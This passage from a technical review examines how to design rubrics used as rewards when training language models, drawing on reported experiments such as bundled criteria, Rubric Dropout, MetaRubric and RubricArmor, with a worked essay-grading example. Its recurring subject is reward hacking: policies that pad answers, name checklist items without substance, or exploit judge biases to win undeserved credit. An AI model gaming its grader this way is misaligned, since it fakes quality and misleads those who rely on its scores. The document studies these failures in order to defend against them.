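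Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the scores on an island always average 0.5. They can't saturate, but they also can't show whether the sketches are getting funnier. That requires a comparison with something outside the island, so Hong and colleagues asked people to rate videos from 1 to 7 and collected 22 ratings for each method. COMIC averaged 3.45 for funniness, compared with 2.73 for OpenAI's Sora 2 and 2.32 for Google's Veo 3.1. When people compared the videos with the average human-made sketch, on a scale where 4 means equally funny, COMIC averaged 3.05.

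The ratings don't isolate the effect of competition, because COMIC also plans scenes, revises shots and makes longer videos than its rivals. A fairer comparison is between the full system and a version of COMIC without repeated refinement. That version's videos beat ordinary human sketches 30 percent of the time, according to a separate language model critic, compared with 44 percent for the full system.

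The critics stay the same as the competing scripts change. Hong and colleagues chose critics whose preferences matched view counts on YouTube. On new examples, these critics could tell the most popular sketches from the least popular 71.6 percent of the time, but from middling ones only 57.8 percent. If such a critic favors callbacks, which are jokes that refer to earlier jokes, losing scripts will add callbacks and the next winner will need even more. A fixed criterion such as "at least two callbacks" would stop rewarding extra callbacks once a script had two. Competition can therefore make the effect of a critic's bias worse, because it removes that limit.

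The islands preserve different kinds of humor only until the end, when scripts from all of them are ranked together in one league and one committee picks the best four.

Jia and colleagues used a similar idea in training, where a judge compared each draft with another from the current policy. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the one trained on scores for individual drafts, so competition between drafts doesn't always amplify a bias toward length.

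### Taste and checkable criteria in the same run

Apparently no study has trained a policy on both kinds of criteria and had independent readers grade each kind separately during training. Liao and colleagues rewarded quality and constraints in separate runs, and when they combined the two, their human graders rated broad qualities such as content.

*Autorubric* comes closest to answering this question because it reports which criteria improved within one run. The policy trained on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. Scores rose most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and facts remained unmet. That category combines style with format, which is often easier to check, so the result may not contradict the common view as much as it seems to. The gains are also in rubric scores, which can't show whether readers would notice an improvement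 or the policy had only learned what its grader rewards.

*Rubric as Reward* reports the opposite pattern in its reasoning experiment, where performance improved on machine-checked criteria and worsened on judged ones. The tasks were logic problems, so the result may not apply to prose. A direct test would be to train two policies on the same writing rubric, each with a different judge, and have readers grade spelling and voice at several points during training.

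## How to design a rubric that will be used as a reward

Suppose a developer turns a teacher's checklist for the essay on school uniforms straight into a weighted sum. It has nine criteria worth ten points, and two drafts earn these scores:

| Criterion | Points | Focused essay | Padded essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a position in the first paragraph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers an objection | 2 | 2 | 0 |
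| Discusses cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses bullying | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discusses discipline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discusses belonging | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a conclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spelling is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a distinctive voice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The focused essay argues that uniforms save families money, gives one family's costs as an example, and spends two paragraphs on the objection that uniforms limit self-expression. The padded essay spends one sentence on each of the four topics and mentions no objections. Both essays are invented and nobody has trained a model on this rubric, so the scores show what the reward favours but not what a model would learn from it.

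### Criteria that must hold together

The padded essay loses two points for ignoring objections but gains three by mentioning more topics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and tested how much it matters by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with different ways of combining the criteria into a reward. In the table below, coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score that published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

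| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in bundles that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten bundles with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

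Reweighting the criteria and shortening the answers hardly helped, but bundling the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. These results suggest that the way a reward adds up its criteria can cause much of the decline by itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to what the rubric left out.

The last row is the method that the paper proposes, protocol-level rubrics. A language model sorts the checklist into two to five bundles that follow the stages of a consultation. It then rewrites each bundle as one description, ending with a failure clause that names something that voids the whole bundle, such as delaying urgent care. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when a draft complies with criterion *i*, and *W<sub>k</sub>* is the total weight of the criteria in bundle *k*, the reward is

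$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Before training, a developer can test for compensation by editing ordinary answers and rescoring them. When the researchers added the name of a checklist item to 300 answers without discussing the item, the weighted sum rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the original criteria were grouped into bundles, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3 points).

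Bundling reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it, because the reward still adds the bundles together. The policy trained on rewritten bundles wrote answers of about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and still scored well below that model on appropriateness. In writing, however, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained policy's texts. The WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 with the weighted sum and to 67.1 with rewritten bundles. For writing, then, bundling looks like a modest improvement on a method that already worked, at least according to LLM judges. The paper doesn't settle why writing was different.

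In the uniform rubric, the position and the objection can form one bundle (3 points), the four topics another (4), and the conclusion and spelling a third (2), with voice left on its own (1). The focused essay now scores 0.60 and the padded essay still scores higher, at 0.70, because the topic bundle awards its points for mentioning all four topics, however thinly. The medical researchers found a similar limit in science, where bundling the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points and rewritten bundles recovered 7.5. Replacing the four topics with "develops at least one reason with a specific example" gives the focused essay 1.00 and the padded essay 0.30.

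The drawback of bundling is that judges often credit a compound criterion when a draft meets only part of it, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. A sensible compromise is to have the judge grade each part separately and a program multiply the verdicts. If a judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion 30 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a draft that neither states nor answers an objection passes both checks 9 percent of the time. But if the judge also withholds 5 percent of deserved credits, a draft that meets all three parts of a bundle gets no credit for it 14 percent of the time. This compromise is an inference, since the medical experiments used one verdict per bundle. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because one vague sentence might cause errors on both checks.

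Large bundles also give the policy less to learn from. When the medical researchers put every criterion in one bundle, all the drafts in about two thirds of GRPO groups received the same reward. Giving partial credit within each bundle worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring (36.3 for appropriateness), so a developer can switch to partial credit if too many drafts tie.

### Weights, vetoes and caps for spelling

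If a rubric gives a point for correct spelling, nearly every draft from a capable model will earn it. The developer can keep the point, make correct spelling a minimum requirement, or use the point for something else.

A minimum requirement can be a veto. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on a set of rules against reward hacking, so breaking any rule reduces the reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. *RUBAS* (2026) is milder, since breaking a strict rule lowers only the score for that rule's dimension.

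A cap on the reward is stricter than a weight but less strict than a veto. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) caps the credit for an answer at a judge's rating of how well its claims are supported. A developer could also cap the reward at 0.50 for an essay with more than one spelling error per 100 words.

The table compares the three options for a GRPO group of three drafts: a strong essay, an equally strong essay with many misspellings, and the padded essay. Advantages are in brackets.

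| Draft | Worth 1 point in 10 | Veto | Cap at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, spelled correctly | 1.00 (+0.9) | 1.00 (+1.4) | 1.00 (+1.4) |
| Strong, misspelled | 0.90 (+0.5) | 0.00 (−1.0) | 0.50 (−0.3) |
| Padded, spelled correctly | 0.30 (−1.4) | 0.30 (−0.3) | 0.30 (−1.0) |

A small weight still reinforces the misspelled essay. A veto discourages it three times as strongly as the padded one, and because the advantage applies to every word, the veto also discourages the essay's good argument. The cap discourages the misspellings and still ranks the argument above the padding. But it gives the same score to all misspelled drafts that would otherwise score above 0.50, so a policy that often misspells would learn little besides spelling.

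Whether to make a criterion a veto matters only when some drafts fail it. A veto makes most sense for a fault that would make any draft useless, and only if the grader is reliable, because a single mistake cancels the draft's scores on every other criterion. These recommendations are inferences. In the closest test on writing, Liao and colleagues penalized drafts that broke a constraint, which improved both the writing and the following of instructions.

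Developers can also give more weight to criteria on which verdicts still vary within a group of drafts, but this can backfire. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, POW3R. Late in training, the stronger judge's score was 27.0 percent with POW3R and 28.2 percent with unchanged weights, and the training judge gave more undeserved credit with POW3R. Yang and colleagues suspect that the method concentrates pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

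Replacing saturated criteria has worked better. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. Whenever all the scripts in a group got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace it with a check for some remaining difference between them. The other criteria stayed as they were, including those that every script failed, since these might be requirements the policy had yet to learn. The final scripts earned these scores out of 100 on twelve fixed measures, averaged over four training runs:

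| Rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 71.98 |
| Replacements that reward a desired quality | 73.96 |
| Replacements that penalize an observed flaw | 75.80 |

In blind comparisons, people also preferred the scripts from the flaw-based version. This is some of the best evidence here for essays, because the task is creative and the comparison isolates the change to the rubric. Later scripts still met most of the earlier requirements, which is some evidence that a fault doesn't return once the reward stops forbidding it. The drawbacks are that a second model has to keep writing criteria during training, and that the meaning of the reward changes as it does. A developer therefore needs a separate fixed measure to track progress. Like this method, *EvoRubric* (2026) removes saturated criteria.

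Flaw-based replacement criteria worked, which seems to conflict with the finding that a judge that only deducted points for faults made answers less varied. One difference is that Tian and colleagues replaced only part of the rubric, so the remaining criteria could still reward good qualities.

In the uniform rubric, the point for spelling can go instead to the criterion "no paragraph repeats an earlier point", which padded essays tend to fail. A program can then check spelling and cap the score of any essay with misspellings, in case they return.

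### Hiding criteria at random

The policy can also exploit a criterion more easily if meeting it earns the same reward at every training step. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues leave a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to every draft for a prompt, so GRPO can still compare the drafts. The method requires no extra grading, because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call and the program leaves some out of the sum.

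The table shows the average score from Claude, the stronger judge in their experiments, over the last 200 of 600 steps:

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
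| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these runs, though hiding 60 percent of the criteria lowered it in another run. Undeserved credit also fell, from 37.3 to 29.5 percent of criteria for the largest model in science. But that model's score still dropped 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were close (69.8 and 67.5), so a developer who can recognize the peak and stop there gains much less from dropout. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

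Yang and colleagues' explanation is that dropout makes the reward noisier for drafts that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two drafts each score 0.4 above the group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both leads average 0.2 before GRPO rescales them. But the first draft's lead is either 0.4 or zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy should therefore learn a one-criterion trick more slowly than a broad improvement. They call this an intuition that they haven't established.

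Randomly hiding criteria during training works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward tidy organization, hiding each one independently at half of the steps removes that reward at only one step in eight. Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, so the reward disappears at half of the steps. It gave better results than independent dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

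Dropout can't make up for a missing criterion, because a criterion absent from the full rubric is also absent from every subset of it. Dropout also suits long checklists better than bundled criteria. The revised uniform rubric has only four scored parts, so dropout would be hard to justify here. Hiding half would leave two, fewer than Yang and colleagues ever allowed.

### Making the judge point to the words

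A vague sentence about how the evidence answers critics of uniforms could still double the padded essay's reward, from 0.30 to 0.60, if the judge accepts it as an answer to an objection.

Fan and Yoon measured how often judges make this kind of mistake. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving the general statements around it. As a control, they had it delete general statements instead. The table shows how often the credit survived:

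| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content therefore lowered the credit given to GPT-4o-mini's answers by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. GPT-5.5 may have left some relevant content in the answers, which would make the problem look worse than it is, but a developer can check by reading a sample of the edits. The test requires no training and works for any criterion that requires specific content.

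MetaRubric, their remedy, replaces the single verdict with three scores between 0 and 1 for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. The vague sentence about critics would score near 0 for content because it names no objection, so a generous score for satisfaction wouldn't raise its credit. MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights as the policy's mistakes change.

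On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. But other training algorithms without these changes came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, so the evidence checks can't account for most of that gain. In a more direct test, removing the checks while keeping the rest of the method lowered the score on hard medical questions by 1.22 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

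A developer also can't just copy the finished rubric. A new policy trained on MetaRubric's final rubric scored 9.04 on the hard medical questions, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. Criteria that correct mistakes one policy made late in training may be a poor guide for a policy that has just started.

For essays, the judge could quote the sentence that states the objection and the sentence that answers it, and a program could confirm that both appear in the draft. The judge would still have to decide whether the second sentence answers the objection. This proposal is an inference from MetaRubric, which used scores.

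Labelled examples can help with that decision. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricForge, which rewrites a rubric based on a judge's mistakes. The judge grades attempts at customer-service tasks whose real outcomes are known. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong and proposes better wording, and the method keeps the rubric whose grades best match the outcomes on separate examples.

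On 52 new failed attempts, the judge wrongly passed 6 with the rewritten rubric and 9 with a general one, but a statistical test of overall agreement found no clear improvement (*p* = 0.248). With either rubric, the judge recognized only 2 of 10 successes. Nobody used the rubric as a reward, so the study didn't test how it would hold up under optimization. The idea could still help with the uniform rubric, since people can label whether an essay answers a specific objection. It is less useful for voice, which has no outcome to label.

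### Attacking the rubric before training

A policy will search for drafts that score well without being good, so a developer can search for them first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor* (a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout), automate this search for each prompt:

1. A language model writes an answer that should get full marks but has a serious defect.
2. The grader confirms the full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect makes the answer substantially worse.
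3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. On nine sets of paired answers, the resulting rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

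Those figures involve no optimization, but the team also trained three policies on the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style. Some margins were tiny, such as 42.4 against 42.2 percent, and GPT-4.1 did all the judging. The main drawback is that RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each prompt, though only once, before training.

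A generator can game the uniform rubric with a four-sentence essay: "Schools should require uniforms. Some say that uniforms stop students from expressing themselves, but students can do that after school. When my school adopted them, our mornings became ten minutes shorter. Uniforms are worth having." The essay takes a position, answers an objection, supports a reason with an example, concludes and doesn't repeat itself, so it earns 0.90 even if the judge gives it no points for voice.

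A minimum length would rule out this essay but encourage padding. It would be better to require the essay to address the most likely objection to its answer, which here might be that school is where students spend most of their day. The focused essay does this in its two paragraphs on the objection. This requirement makes the rubric harder to satisfy with little effort, but it also makes the rubric harder to check, because deciding which objection is most likely takes judgment.

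RubricArmor requires each criterion to test one thing. A developer can still use bundling by repairing the separate criteria first and then bundling them, although neither team tested this combination.

Repairs should start with the flaws that the policy is likely to find. By combining the judge's errors with the policy's habits, Lyu and colleagues predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first. In four further runs, they added a rule to block one flaw. The policy exploited a different flaw each time, and their method had predicted that flaw in three of the four runs.

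### Where taste belongs

Leaving voice out of the reward is the simplest way to stop a policy from learning one judge's taste, but the reward then does nothing to prevent flat prose. When Liao and colleagues rewarded only the satisfaction of constraints, the writing got worse.

Using several judges can average out their individual quirks, but not the ones they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four models, including the one being trained, as the reward. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. No one has tested whether a more varied panel would do better on voice, and such a panel would still favour the majority's style.

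Comparing drafts with each other has better support than scoring each draft alone. *UniCreative* (2026), a method for training creative-writing models, uses comparisons because a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference. *MatrixReward* (2026) compared drafts on each criterion separately and averaged 63.02 across four benchmarks, while a version that scored each draft alone averaged 57.86. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, however, people usually saw no difference between models trained in these two ways.

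Comparisons have several drawbacks. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 drafts takes 120 judgments, while scoring each draft separately takes 16. Judges also tend to favour whichever text comes first. *Writing-RL* (2025) reduces both problems by comparing each draft only with one high-quality reference and always putting the draft second. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an overall preference doesn't show which criteria a draft met. Comparing the drafts on voice alone avoids most of that problem.

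Some systems already combine rubric criteria with comparisons. According to Shan and Shao, the speech model Step-Audio-R1.5 uses rubrics for content and consistency, and preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers using criteria adapted to each pair, and adds yes-or-no criteria as guardrails.

A run with the settings in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produces 153,600 drafts. People can't grade them all, but they can read a sample every few dozen steps and stop the run if the essays begin to sound alike. Shan and Shao propose an automatic alarm that grades a fixed set of texts throughout training and requests human review when the new scores no longer correlate with the original ones. Nobody has validated this alarm. It can detect a change in the judge, but it can't detect drift in the policy's writing. An unchanged judge will keep giving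 the same texts the same scores, so an audit has to include new drafts.

The uniform rubric can combine these options by giving voice one point, awarded by comparing drafts, and having people read samples. Even one point can have a large influence, though. If the drafts tie on everything else, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes voice count as much as if it were worth all ten points. Skipping that division would keep voice's influence small.

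### The revised rubric

| Part | Points | How it is graded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument: a position, a specific objection, an answer, and a response to the likeliest reply | 3 if all hold | Separate verdicts with quotations, multiplied by a program | Training experiments support bundles; separate verdicts and quotations are inferences |
| At least one reason with a specific example | 4 | One verdict with a quotation | Inference from the results of rewriting criteria |
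| Form: a conclusion and no repeated points | 2 if both hold | Separate verdicts, multiplied by a program | Training on video scripts supports replacing saturated criteria with checks for flaws |
| Voice | 1 | Share of comparisons won against other drafts | Training experiments support comparisons, but not for voice alone |
| Spelling | Reward capped at 0.50 above one error per 100 words | A program | Inference |

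Suppose the focused essay wins both of its comparisons on voice and the padded essay beats the four-sentence one. With correct verdicts, the original and revised rubrics give these rewards:

| Essay | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Four sentences | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The four-sentence essay still earns 0.40 for a single remark about shorter mornings, so that criterion is the next one to attack.
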